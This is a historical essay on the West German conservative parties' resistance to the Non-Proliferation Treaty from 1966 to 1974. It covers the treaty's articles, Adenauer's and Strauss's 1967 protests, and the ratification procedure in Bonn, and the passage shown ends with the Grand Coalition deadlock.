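# The CDU/CSU and West Germany's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1966–1974

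## The treaty, the parties and the steps to ratification in Bonn

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and West Germany signed it on 28 November 1969. The parliament in Bonn approved it on 20 February 1974, and it became binding on West Germany on 2 May 1975. West Germany's signature was among the most important to the treaty's sponsors because the country was a threshold state, meaning it had no nuclear weapons but had the technical means to build them. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* describes preventing a West German bomb as a key concern of politicians and diplomats in both East and West. Yet much of the CDU/CSU, the country's main conservative group, resisted the treaty for about seven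 years, against the wishes of the United States, on which West Germany depended for its defence.

### What the treaty asks

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met this definition, so every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), the bill with which the West German government asked parliament to approve the treaty, contains the treaty's full text.

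Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, "or control over such weapons or explosive devices directly, or indirectly", and from helping non-nuclear states to make or acquire them. Non-nuclear states promise in Article II not to receive such transfers, not to make or otherwise acquire the weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Both articles also cover peaceful nuclear explosives, since a device for digging a canal would also work as a bomb.

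The words "control" and "indirectly", which the treaty does not define, caused disputes in Bonn. The German translation of "control" is *Verfügungsgewalt*, roughly the power to decide what happens to a thing. The scope of the two words mattered in practice because West German forces had operated missiles for American nuclear warheads since the late 1950s, with the warheads in American custody. Deputies were still arguing about it in 1974.

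Article III requires each non-nuclear state to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state agrees the details with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, either alone or together with other states. The joint option mattered to West Germany because it already belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had its own inspectors. The article also forbids any party to supply a non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed for processing it, unless the material comes under safeguards. It therefore affected both the nuclear fuel West Germany imported and the reactors it hoped to export.

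The nuclear-weapon states took on no matching duty to open their own civilian plants to inspection. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson tried to reduce this inequality by offering to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those of direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer.

The non-nuclear states got Articles IV and VI in return for their promise. Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no date and does not specify any weapons. The memorandum attached to the Bundestag bill conceded that Article VI did not oblige the nuclear powers to take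 any concrete measures, but called the treaty the only practical means of moving them towards disarmament.

Under Article X, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and to the UN Security Council. Twenty-five years after the treaty's entry into force, a conference was to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Susanna Schrafstetter notes in *The Long Shadow of the Past* that German critics disliked the 25-year term because it exceeded that of the NATO treaty. They feared that West Germany might still be bound by the treaty after the alliance that made this commitment tolerable had ended.

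### What West Germany had already given up in 1954

West Germany had already accepted limits on nuclear weapons before the NPT. In London on 3 October 1954, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that the Federal Republic undertook "not to manufacture in its territory" any atomic, chemical or biological weapons. Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands recorded their agreement in a protocol, reproduced in GHDI's *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954). Adenauer also accepted inspection by the Western European organisation that these states formed. The declaration was a condition of West Germany's rearmament and entry into NATO.

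Adenauer's renunciation of atomic weapons was strict in one respect, because the protocol provided no procedure for lifting it. In the same declaration he gave up some conventional arms, such as long-range missiles and larger warships, but those restrictions could be lifted if NATO's commander and Bonn requested it and two-thirds of the allies then voted in favor.

The promise was otherwise narrow, covering only the manufacture of the weapons on West German soil. Schrafstetter points out that Bonn could still acquire nuclear weapons from someone else, or help to produce them jointly in another country. Hansard for 24 November 1954 records a British MP, Woodrow Wyatt, asking whether the new agreements needed a further protocol, since the articles he cited did not specifically limit West German stocks of atomic weapons. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that another article already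 gave an adequate means of controlling what all the members, including West Germany, possessed. On Eden's reading, an arrangement among allies would control West German possession, but Adenauer had made no promise about it.

The government's 1973 memorandum listed three ways the NPT would widen the 1954 renunciation. West Germany would give up owning nuclear weapons and gaining direct or indirect control over them, as well as producing them. The promise would apply everywhere, which would rule out joint production abroad. West Germany would also be bound to every party to the treaty, whereas in 1954 it had bound itself only to its allies.

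Conservatives found the third change the hardest to accept because one of those parties was the Soviet Union, which would gain a legal right to complain about West Germany's nuclear arrangements, including those inside NATO. Communist East Germany, which Bonn did not recognise as a foreign state, also joined the treaty.

Germany was divided, and the Soviet Union stood in the way of reunification on Western terms. Some in Bonn therefore also saw the mere possibility of a West German bomb as something to bargain with. In *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, Malin (1967), a State Department official, traced all of Bonn's difficulties with the treaty to "one basic unspoken consideration", a reluctance to give up access to nuclear arms for ever without progress on reunification. He was an American inferring motives that, by his own account, the Germans did not voice, and "all" is surely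 too strong. But Schrafstetter finds the same bargaining idea in Adenauer's policy of the 1950s, which lends his reading some support.

### The parties and the people

Four parties mattered in the Bundestag, the elected chamber of the West German parliament. The Christian Democratic Union (CDU) was a broad conservative party that ran candidates everywhere except Bavaria. The Christian Social Union (CSU) ran only in Bavaria and was somewhat further to the right. The Social Democratic Party (SPD) was the main party of the left. The Free Democratic Party (FDP) was a small liberal party that usually decided which of the larger parties could govern.

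The CDU and CSU never competed for the same voters, and in the Bundestag they sat as a single parliamentary group, the Union. They remained separate parties with their own chairmen, and either could end the arrangement, which gave the CSU more influence than its size suggests. After the 1965 election the Union held 245 of the 496 seats with full voting rights and the SPD held 202. The CSU held 49 of the Union's seats, and without them the CDU would have had fewer seats than the SPD.

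Six politicians recur in the story:

- Konrad Adenauer (CDU), chancellor from 1949 to 1963, gave the 1954 renunciation and spent some of his last months attacking the NPT.
- Franz Josef Strauss, chairman of the CSU and a former defence minister, was finance minister from 1966 to 1969 and ready to break with his partners over the treaty.
- Kurt Georg Kiesinger (CDU) was chancellor from 1966 to 1969 and had to hold together a cabinet that disagreed about it.
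- Willy Brandt, chairman of the SPD, was Kiesinger's foreign minister and then chancellor himself from 1969 to 1974.
- Kurt Birrenbach, a CDU deputy and industrialist with good connections in Washington, was one of the Union's specialists in foreign policy.
- Alois Mertes worked on the treaty as a diplomat in the Foreign Office, where he belonged to its opponents, and entered the Bundestag for the CDU in 1972.

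### The surprise of autumn 1966

For most of the 1960s Bonn hoped for a share in NATO's nuclear weapons through the Multilateral Force (MLF), a planned fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several allied countries. The Soviet Union refused to sign any non-proliferation treaty that would allow such a force. Washington had lost interest in building the fleet by the end of 1964, but its draft treaties continued to allow for it for almost two more years. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard (CDU), Adenauer's successor, was assured of this in Washington in September and again in December 1965.

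Then the American position changed. *Consultations with the FRG* (Gottfried William Moser, 1967), written for the US arms control agency after the Germans had complained, reconstructs the sequence. In July 1966 the agency's head, William Foster, told two ministers in Bonn that official policy had not changed, but that he personally saw no sense in holding out for a shared force. In August, talks with the Soviets in Geneva began to loosen both sides' positions. By 20 September the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, was raising the subject with his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, over lunch, according to the Soviet record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966).

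On 18 October Rusk decided to show Moscow a new Article I that excluded the shared force before showing it to the Germans or any other NATO ally. He saw no use in stirring up the allies until he knew that the Soviets were serious, and he reasoned that nothing would be binding until the allies had been consulted. He did let the American ambassador to NATO state there the general principle that the United States would neither transfer nuclear weapons nor give up control over them, and he thought this would forewarn the Germans. Moser advised defending the decision on those grounds. He also admitted that Washington's earlier, very firm support of German interests was now causing it difficulties. Washington had given the Germans assurances for years, and they learned late that these no longer held.

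Erhard's government was collapsing in the same weeks. The FDP left it in late October over a budget dispute. Schrafstetter counts the superpower agreement among the causes of Erhard's fall, because Erhard had staked his prestige on the MLF. The agreement can only have contributed, since Bonn did not yet have the new text. On 1 December the Union and the SPD formed the Grand Coalition, with Kiesinger as chancellor and Brandt as foreign minister. The coalition held 447 of the 496 seats, leaving the FDP as the only opposition.

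Rusk gave Brandt the agreed wording of Articles I and II in Paris on 16 December, when the new government was about two weeks old. By then, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, many West Germans thought the country had no real choice but to join. The cabinet was split from the outset on whether to join and on what terms.

### From cabinet decision to deposit

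Joining a treaty of this kind took West Germany several steps, and different people could stop it at different ones.

The first step in joining a treaty is signature, which the West German cabinet can approve without a vote in parliament. Brandt's cabinet unanimously agreed to sign the NPT on the morning of 28 November 1969, and the ambassadors in Washington, London and Moscow signed it the same day. Their signatures stated an intention to join but did not yet bind the country. Bonn attached conditions, including that it would not ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed how the IAEA would check Euratom's safeguards. This condition determined the timetable for ratification, as the verification agreement was not concluded until 5 April 1973.

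Parliament becomes involved at ratification. Article 59(2) of the constitution, the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), requires a federal law for certain treaties. The Federal Constitutional Court restates the rule as covering treaties that regulate the Federation's political relations or touch on matters of federal legislation. The government placed the NPT in the first category. The approval law is very short, and its main article does little more than state parliament's consent to the treaty. Deputies can approve or reject the treaty but cannot amend its text.

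A government bill goes first to the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the governments of the federal states vote. On 6 July 1973 the Bundesrat put off its final opinion until the bill came back from the Bundestag. It complained that the verification agreement was long and complicated, and that it had not had time to judge whether German industry would be at a disadvantage to competitors in nuclear-weapon states and in countries outside the treaty. Brandt sent the bill to the Bundestag on 10 September.

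The bill has a first reading in the Bundestag and then goes to the committees, with the foreign affairs committee in the lead on a treaty like this one. The committees examine it, question ministers and officials, and report back with a recommendation. The full house then debates the bill again and can pass it by a simple majority of the votes cast.

Deputies from West Berlin took part in that vote, but the clerks recorded their votes separately and did not count them towards the result, as in every full-house vote on a federal law. Berlin was legally still under the authority of the wartime Allies. When the American, British and French military governors approved the Basic Law in 1949, they stipulated that Berlin should have no voting members in the federal parliament and that the Federation should not govern the city. West Berlin's assembly therefore chose the city's 22 deputies, who could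 speak in debates and work in committees in Bonn.

After the Bundestag passes a bill, the bill returns to the Bundesrat. Some laws need the Bundesrat's consent. It can only object to others, and the Bundestag can override the objection. The opening formula of the NPT bill names only the Bundestag, which is how German drafters write a law that does not need the Bundesrat's consent. The government evidently did not think it needed that consent.

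Finally, the federal president signs the law and the instrument of ratification, the document that declares the country bound. The government deposits that instrument with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. For a country that ratifies after the treaty is already in force, as West Germany did, the treaty takes effect on the day of deposit. An approval law permits the deposit but does not set a date for it. The European Commission had urged Euratom's non-nuclear members to deposit together, which gave Bonn a reason to wait for the others.

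### Timeline, 1966–1975

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 October 1966 | Rusk decides to show the new Article I to Moscow before the allies |
| 1 December 1966 | The Grand Coalition takes office under Kiesinger |
| 16 December 1966 | Rusk gives Brandt the text of Articles I and II |
| 28 April 1967 | Washington gives Moscow the American interpretations, its statements of what the treaty would still permit within NATO and for a united Europe; Moscow makes no comment |
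| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
| 28 September 1969 | A federal election leads to an SPD–FDP government under Brandt |
| 28 November 1969 | West Germany signs |
| 5 March 1970 | The NPT enters into force for its first parties |
| 5 April 1973 | Euratom, its non-nuclear members and the IAEA sign the verification agreement |
| 10 September 1973 | Brandt sends the approval bill to the Bundestag |
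| 20 February 1974 | The Bundestag approves the treaty |
| 2 May 1975 | West Germany deposits its instrument of ratification and becomes a party |

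## Adenauer, Strauss and the protest of February 1967

Kiesinger's government had received the American wording of Articles I and II about two months earlier, and by February 1967 the argument over it had spread to the newspapers. On 5 February Werner Marx, a CDU defence specialist, warned in *Welt am Sonntag* that the coming decisions on the treaty would affect Germany more deeply than any since 1950. On 15 February Strauss told the chancellor that he would never agree to a German signature (*Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, 1967). A day later Adenauer, who was 91 and died two months later, attacked the superpowers' negotiations in a Madrid lecture, *El papel de Europa en el mundo* (1967). Kiesinger too complained of "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow. According to Kuentzel (2014), in *Bonn und die Bombe*, this was the only time the treaty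 mattered much to the wider West German public, and the interest took the form of nationalist indignation.

### The two slogans

People mostly remember the protest for two phrases. Adenauer supposedly called the treaty a "Morgenthau Plan squared", and Strauss supposedly called it a "Versailles of cosmic dimensions". Both attributions may be right, but the evidence for them is thin. Schrafstetter quotes "a Versailles of cosmic dimension" in English, next to "worse than the Morgenthau plan" and "another Yalta", as reactions from the CSU and parts of the CDU, without giving the speakers, date or audience. "Morgenthau Plan squared" lacks even a quotation of this kind. The original German, date, occasion and audience of both phrases are therefore not established, though the newspapers of early 1967 may well contain them. Neither phrase appears in Strauss's letter of 15 February.

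Strauss had already compared the proposed NPT to Versailles in the *Rheinischer Merkur*, a conservative weekly, on 27 August 1965. The United States had presented its first draft treaty ten days earlier, and a federal election was about three weeks away. Strauss warned of "eine Art 'militärisches Versailles'", a kind of military Versailles, which others would impose on the world's third-largest economic power. He argued from history that sooner or later "a new Führer type" would promise nuclear weapons to a Germany treated in this way, and would probably get them.

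The Morgenthau comparison can be firmly traced to a 1968 polemic by Marcel Hepp, who ran the CSU's newspaper *Bayernkurier* and was Strauss's personal assistant. Hepp wrote that Henry Morgenthau was "noch ein blutiges Greenhorn" (still an utter greenhorn) compared with the "accomplices" negotiating in Geneva. Kuentzel also quotes Hepp's expectation that the treaty would bring about the "Fellachisierung" of the West, its reduction to a population of fellahin, or peasants.

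West German readers knew what the two names meant. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 ended the First World War between Germany and the Allies. Under its terms, Germany lost territory and all its colonies, had to pay reparations and cut its army to 100,000 men, and could not have tanks, submarines or military aircraft. The victors settled the terms among themselves, let the German delegation comment only in writing, and threatened to resume the war if Germany refused to sign. Germans called the treaty a *Diktat*, a dictated peace, and Hitler's promise to tear it up accounted for much of his early appeal.

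The US Treasury drew up the Morgenthau Plan in 1944 under its secretary, Henry Morgenthau. *Bonner Republik* (2009) describes it as a proposal to turn Germany back into an "Agrarstaat", an agrarian state. The Allies never carried it out as written, but in Germany the name came to stand for a wish to ruin the country economically.

Critics who invoked "Versailles" meant that the victors were again forcing unequal arms limits on Germany, and Strauss also used the comparison to warn that humiliation breeds dictators. The "Morgenthau" comparison concerned industry. In Schrafstetter's reconstruction, the treaty's opponents believed that inspections applying only to non-nuclear states would hold back West German civilian nuclear technology, adding economic punishment to military weakness.

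That second charge was somewhat persuasive because expectations of nuclear power were so high. It contributed almost nothing to West Germany's energy supply in the mid-1960s, but the government had put 4.3 billion marks into it by the end of 1966. Forecasters expected it to provide 35 to 40 per cent of the country's electricity by 1980, and some estimated that reactor exports would be worth more than 200 billion marks by 1990. A politician who believed these figures could plausibly think that restricting nuclear technology would hold back the whole economy.

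### Strauss's letter, claim by claim

Strauss marked his letter to Kiesinger "Personal!" and addressed him as a friend, but the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported on it three days later. He had two complaints about how the matter was being handled. He wrote that the treaty was being "imposed on us", and that Brandt, who had just been in the United States, seemed to have voiced some misgivings there, accepted soothing explanations and then hinted that Bonn would soon sign.

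Brandt's party had reason to think the coalition had already agreed to sign the treaty. Helmut Schmidt, a leading SPD deputy, told a study group on 30 January that the coalition partners had agreed in their talks of late 1966 to try to keep open the possibility of a European nuclear force, but that West Germany would not in the end refuse to sign. Kiesinger's opening statement to parliament had not mentioned the NPT.

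Strauss argued that the treaty would make Germany "the divided object of a super-cartel of the world powers". He meant that the United States and the Soviet Union would keep the decisive weapons for themselves and run the rest of the world together, with Germany still divided. He was partly right, because the two governments had agreed Articles I and II before any ally saw them. But his description of the nuclear order was greatly exaggerated. The two powers went on arming against each other, and France and China, which already had the bomb, stayed out of the treaty for decades.

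West Germany bought enriched uranium for its reactors from the United States. Strauss wrote that Washington was "allegedly" threatening to withdraw the supply, but he gave no source for this. In the next sentence he treated the threat as fact and urged Kiesinger not to give in to "the American blackmail".

The United States did have this leverage, whether or not anyone had threatened to use it. Kuentzel lists several steps Washington had already taken. In August 1965 it began to require special permission for the export of certain nuclear products. In January 1966 its atomic energy authority unexpectedly withdrew a promise to help build a German-American fast-breeder test reactor, a type that produces more plutonium than it consumes. It also stopped helping West Germany with reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. Strauss's suspicion thus had a basis in American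 export policy, but Washington had taken these steps without any treaty, and refusing to sign would hardly have undone them.

The claim that the treaty would "eliminate Europe's prospects for a political unification" reflected the hope of Strauss and the CSU that West Germany would merge into a European political union that had nuclear weapons. They knew that a national German nuclear force was out of the question for the time being. Strauss had suggested in 1965 that countries without the bomb could contribute money and scientists to European nuclear armament, which in practice meant the French or British programme, and receive a say in strategy in return. He therefore thought the main problem with the American draft of August 1965 was a clause that forbade non-nuclear states to help anyone make nuclear weapons.

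The final Article II is narrower on this point and does not ban giving help to an existing nuclear power. The other half of the bargain, a German say in strategy, was still in doubt because it might amount to the indirect control that both articles prohibit. Nobody could be sure what counted as indirect control, and the American interpretations came only in April, two months after the letter. Strauss was right that the treaty made his particular route to a European force harder, but it did not obstruct political union as such.

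He also warned that the treaty would "destroy even the remaining alliance spirit within NATO". The Germans had a fair grievance because Rusk had chosen to consult Moscow before the allies, and Strauss was not alone in feeling it. But the forecast was wrong, since NATO outlasted the Soviet Union.

Strauss ended the letter by saying what he himself would do. He would "under no circumstances" consent to a cabinet decision based on the argument that West Germany had no choice anyway. He would fight the treaty "with ultimate vigor", first inside the responsible bodies and then in public, because he had reached the limit set by conscience, where "opportunism and tactics" ended. He wrote that a government that signed would have given up the most essential right of sovereignty "out of weakness or blindness". This left Kiesinger very little to negotiate with. Better wording might have reduced the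 harms behind most of the objections, but Strauss did not ask for it or list any terms on which he would accept the treaty.

### What the critics had read

It is unclear which text Strauss was attacking. In 1965 he had a complete American draft. In February 1967 the government had the wording of Articles I and II that Rusk had given Brandt in December, and a senior minister could presumably have asked to see it. Yet Strauss quoted no article in the letter, and the only sources he mentioned were the press of recent days and "some other information", including telephone calls from members of the European Commission in Brussels. Adenauer, who no longer held government office, also cited no text when he attacked the aims of the American-Soviet negotiations in Madrid.

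The treaty was also still unfinished. In a secret letter of 20 January, Brandt had told the chancellery that Bonn was still in an "information phase", with consultations to follow, and could not yet decide whether to join. The United States and the Soviet Union presented their first matching drafts in August 1967. These included an early form of Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy, but left the article on inspection blank. Article VI, on disarmament, followed in January 1968.

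Much of what now makes the two comparisons look absurd became public only after February 1967. At the time, the critics were reacting to a partial text, to how they had learned of it, and to rumours about the rest.

### What Adenauer wanted to keep

Adenauer gave his lecture on 16 February at the Ateneo, a cultural society in Madrid, the day after an audience with Spain's head of state, Francisco Franco. His subject was Europe's loss of power since 1900. By his figures, Europe without the Soviet Union had 425 million people and 27 per cent of the world's industrial production in 1960, against 33 per cent for the United States and 18 per cent for the Soviet Union. Yet Europe had little political weight. Adenauer said the two great powers were now negotiating to make the production and possession of nuclear weapons their exclusive privilege, which he saw as the greatest danger to all other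 peoples. He wanted Europe to form a political union quickly, with France and West Germany as its core and in whatever legal form was possible. He argued that the superpowers would have to listen to a united Europe, though they could ignore any single European country.

Much of the attack was about peaceful technology. *Testamento Político de Adenauer*, a Spanish summary of the lecture, opens with his claim that the planned agreement would let the superpowers dominate the world's politics and economy. A passage printed with *Alarma a Europa* (1967), a comment on the lecture, warns that Europeans could fall under Russian control in producing atomic energy for peaceful purposes. In the German version Adenauer called it absurd to inspect only the countries without nuclear weapons: "Wir können nicht kontrollierte Objekte der herrschenden nuklearen Staaten werden." ("We cannot become controlled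 objects of the ruling nuclear states.")

In September 1965 Adenauer told his son Paul in private that the treaty would amount to a kind of standstill agreement between the Americans and the Soviets "whose victims we are", and that West Germany would become a second-class nation. A few weeks before the Madrid lecture he told Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, that Washington should not even consider a treaty that gave West Germany an inferior status forever.

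Historians disagree about what lay behind this. Geppert and Löttel (2025), in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, sort them into two schools. The larger one holds that Adenauer reluctantly accepted the 1954 renunciation as a condition of joining the West. The other, whose best-known member is the American historian Marc Trachtenberg, argues that Adenauer's central and carefully hidden aim was to make West Germany a sovereign nuclear power. Geppert and Löttel place Kuentzel in this second school. They think both schools share the unproven assumption that Adenauer wanted German nuclear weapons in principle and that only outside circumstances held him back.

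Much of the dispute concerns a conversation at the London conference of 1954, which Adenauer described in his 1966 memoirs. He wrote that after he had renounced the production of atomic, biological and chemical weapons, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, walked over and remarked loudly that the promise surely held only *rebus sic stantibus* ("as things stand"). Under this doctrine of international law, a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from an obligation. Adenauer claimed to have answered, just as loudly, that Dulles had understood him correctly.

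Johann Adolf von Kielmansegg, who was there as Adenauer's interpreter and military adviser, remembered the exchange differently more than twenty years later. By his account, Dulles thanked the chancellor and said he understood his concern about the future, and Adenauer replied that he should first get his twelve divisions, and then they could talk further. Adenauer's biographer Hans-Peter Schwarz concluded that the chancellor never meant the renunciation as the last word. Another biographer, Henning Köhler, dismissed the remark about the divisions as idle talk and thought it impossible that Dulles had mentioned the doctrine.

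Contemporary records support Köhler's account of what happened in London and Schwarz's account of what Adenauer came to think. Adenauer did not mention any legal reservation when he explained the renunciation to the Bundestag on 5 October 1954, or to his party's executive a week later. The first documented mention dates from a cabinet meeting on 20 July 1956, after reports that the United States planned to cut conventional forces and rely more on nuclear weapons. He returned to it often after that. That October he told the cabinet that West Germany should use Euratom to gain the ability to make its own nuclear weapons as quickly as possible. In February 1957 he said that West Germany could revoke the renunciation at any time.

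According to an extract from the minutes of 19 December 1956, Adenauer said that the government should demand the production of nuclear weapons in West Germany. The remark seems to have been too extreme even for the files. A month later the chancellery asked all recipients of the minutes to exchange the page, and the official version lacks the sentence.

Geppert and Löttel still find no evidence that Adenauer ever took concrete steps to revise the renunciation. But in 1957 he let Strauss, then his defence minister, pursue secret arms cooperation with France and Italy that might have had a nuclear component. According to Strauss's memoirs, Adenauer told him to go ahead but added that if there was trouble, "I know nothing about it". De Gaulle ended the project. Geppert and Löttel conclude that Adenauer wanted to leave the question undecided. A German bomb was unattractive to him because he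 deeply distrusted his fellow Germans' political judgement, but he also feared permanent dependence on an American president who might not risk a nuclear war for Berlin. He told de Gaulle in 1963 that Germany wanted no atomic bombs "unless developments in the world force it".

Their reading fits the documents better than the theory of a hidden master plan, which makes it hard to explain why so little was ever done. The part about distrust is weaker, and Geppert and Löttel admit they cannot prove that distrust caused Adenauer's restraint. But their reading does make sense of his anger in 1967. He gave up little by making a promise he believed he could take back. The NPT would extend that promise to the Soviet Union and leave formal withdrawal under Article X as the only way out. Geppert and Löttel suggest that the story about Dulles was part of the same quarrel. Adenauer published it during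 the West German debate over the NPT, and it allowed him to say that he had never meant the renunciation of 1954 to be permanent.

### Versailles and Morgenthau against the treaty

Versailles was much the better of the two comparisons. The NPT's obligations were unequal, and the two leading nuclear powers had drafted them. The treaties also shared a feature that the critics of early 1967 could not yet see. The Versailles disarmament clauses opened by suggesting that German disarmament would make possible a general limitation of arms, and Germans complained for years that the victors had not disarmed in turn. Article VI of the NPT likewise promises disarmament without setting a date.

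Soviet behaviour also gave West Germans reason to feel that they were still being treated as a defeated enemy. Schrafstetter notes that Moscow regarded a West German signature as one of the most important elements of the peace treaty that the division of Germany had postponed. During the negotiations it claimed a right to intervene in Germany under Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter, which concern the enemy states of the Second World War. On a visit to London, the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, said that West Germany would have to sign whether it liked it or not, and his British hosts did not contradict him.

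The NPT differed from Versailles both in its terms and in how countries came to join it. Versailles was written for Germany, while the NPT put the same duties on Sweden, Japan, Italy and every other member without nuclear weapons. It took no land or money from West Germany and did not restrict its conventional army. Bonn was under heavy pressure to join but was not threatened with invasion if it refused, and it took sixteen months to sign after the treaty opened for signature and more than five years after that to ratify.

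The West Germans also did not have to accept the text as it stood. According to the archive's summary of the Wilson Center's *The President's Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral), April 1967, Background Paper* (1967), Washington had worked West German suggestions into the draft by that April. The German delegation at Versailles had won very few such changes.

The Morgenthau comparison is much weaker. The treaty expressly protected civilian nuclear energy and was not a plan to abolish industry, although inspectors might be a nuisance and companies' worries about them came up again in 1974. West Germany also went on to expand its nuclear industry. The government's third nuclear programme, adopted in 1967, nearly doubled state spending on the field, and utilities ordered their first commercial reactors that year, mainly for political reasons in Kuentzel's view. In March 1970, a few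 months after signing the NPT, West Germany agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium by centrifuge. That technology reduced its dependence on American fuel and was also one of the more direct routes to material for a bomb. The industry itself disliked the alarm, and in March 1967 its trade journal, *Atomwirtschaft*, objected to the "Hysterie" against the treaty.

### History as a weapon, and the replies

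This way of arguing was not new. Schrafstetter calls it *Geschichtspolitik*, the politics of history, which the historian Edgar Wolfrum defined as using history's power to mobilise or discredit for political gain. The left had done it with equal force in 1958, when the Bundestag debated equipping the West German army to fire American nuclear weapons. Fritz Erler of the SPD said that a speech by Strauss reminded him of Goebbels calling for total war. Schmidt compared the decision to the Enabling Act of 1933, the law that gave Hitler dictatorial power. In 1963 conservatives likened the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests above ground, to Versailles and Yalta, and Strauss connected it with the Munich agreement of 1938.

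The warning about a new Führer had also persuaded some officials abroad for a while. Schrafstetter shows that some in Washington and a few in London accepted that lasting inferiority might push West Germany towards nationalism or a deal with Moscow, and this was one reason for offering it a share in the Multilateral Force. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, used the same history to support the opposite policy. In 1963 he wrote to President Kennedy that if the Germans now gave up nuclear weapons voluntarily, together with many other states, they would lose no face, and no future nationalist could present the limits of 1954 as "another Versailles". Macmillan had seen the weakness in Strauss's argument, which was that whether the treaty felt like Versailles depended partly on whether German politicians told people that it did.

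The SPD answered the protest with its own conditions. Brandt welcomed a treaty provided that it left civilian nuclear energy unrestricted and obliged the superpowers to disarm. He had raised the treaty's effect on industry before most of the Union did. In August 1965 he promised that an SPD government would promote a non-proliferation agreement while insisting that German industry must not suffer.

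Some of Brandt's colleagues were less enthusiastic. Schmidt told a closed meeting in May 1966 that he doubted such a treaty was desirable for West Germany as long as the nuclear powers were using it to strengthen their own position. Herbert Wehner, the party's chief strategist, said openly in 1968 that he viewed it with considerable scepticism and that it suited Moscow to keep the Federal Republic as a whipping boy. Kuentzel therefore argues that the two sides differed mainly over what a refusal to sign would do. Brandt's party expected it to isolate the country and wreck any opening to the East. Many of the treaty's opponents in the Union thought signing would give Moscow a concession for nothing in return, and some of them did not want an opening to the East anyway.

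The journalist Reinhard Appel criticised both camps. He thought the CDU should stop behaving as if West Germany were a world power, and he found the Social Democrats too eager to put on "the hair shirt of the nation". He argued that West Germany had to accept that its past made it a special case, so it should join the negotiations and press for fair terms for all non-nuclear states. Other left-liberal writers said that a country with two world wars on its conscience was badly placed to lead an international opposition. Student protesters were then comparing the American war in Vietnam to Hitler's, and *Der Spiegel* remarked that red and black were marching separately against the same enemy, the Americans. The *New York Times* wrote that the West German government, of all governments, could not stay out of the treaty.

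American officials worried less about the slogans than about the reluctance behind them. Malin, writing for President Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral in April, observed that the Germans saw little benefit for themselves in the treaty but knew that the international pressure to sign would be "tremendous". Some in the State Department wondered whether West Germany might do better to take the lead and win moral respect by calling on others to renounce the bomb. Schrafstetter found no sign that anyone in Bonn discussed the idea.

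The language became more moderate after it was badly received abroad. By then, in Schrafstetter's judgement, it had damaged legitimate criticisms that many other non-nuclear states shared, about civilian research, the treaty's duration and the lack of security guarantees. Neither Hepp nor the conservative newspaper publisher Axel Springer set off the wave of outrage at home that Strauss had hoped for, and Strauss turned increasingly to obstruction inside the cabinet, later backed by a threat to split the Union.

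## The Grand Coalition deadlock under Kiesinger, 1967–1969

Obstruction suited Strauss because West Germany stayed outside the treaty as long as the cabinet did nothing. The NPT set no deadline for joining, so Kiesinger could put the question off without formally refusing.

Kiesinger had good reason to delay a decision on signing. As chancellor he had the constitutional right to set the general direction of policy, but he depended on two partners who wanted opposite things. He might lose the CSU if he signed and the SPD if he openly refused, and a refusal would certainly annoy Washington. Delay kept both partners in the coalition for the moment, and new excuses for it kept turning up. Until July 1968 the treaty was still under negotiation, and Bonn was trying to change the text, influence the American interpretations and get assurances for countries without nuclear weapons. Seven weeks after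 the treaty opened for signature, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. By the time that shock had faded, a federal election was only months away.

### What the coalition's leaders wanted

In November 1967 an American diplomat wrote that among the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials in Bonn "there is not one who supports the NPT". The Wilson Center, which quotes him, also notes that West German governments accepted the principle of non-proliferation and that nobody was proposing a national German bomb. The dispute was over whether to join this particular treaty, which hardly anyone in Bonn liked.

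Kiesinger shared much of the resentment, as his complaint of "atomic complicity" had shown in February 1967. In January 1968 newspapers reported that he had called the latest draft unacceptable. When an American envoy asked about the reports, Georg Ferdinand Duckwitz, state secretary in the Foreign Office, denied only that the chancellor had said it "in this form". But Kiesinger never committed himself to rejecting the treaty in all circumstances, as Strauss did, or to signing it soon, as Brandt wanted. Either position would have divided the CDU, whose chairman he had become in May 1967. Kuentzel describes the CDU of these years as undecided and torn, and the CSU as in "Fundamentalopposition".

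Brandt wanted to sign the treaty. His writing to Kiesinger focused on the damage that hesitation was doing and said little about the treaty's merits, so the American diplomat's remark applied fairly well even to him.

Strauss had already declared in his letter of February 1967 that he would never consent. The Wilson Center takes this to mean that accession was unthinkable while he sat in the cabinet, and hence while the CSU belonged to the coalition.

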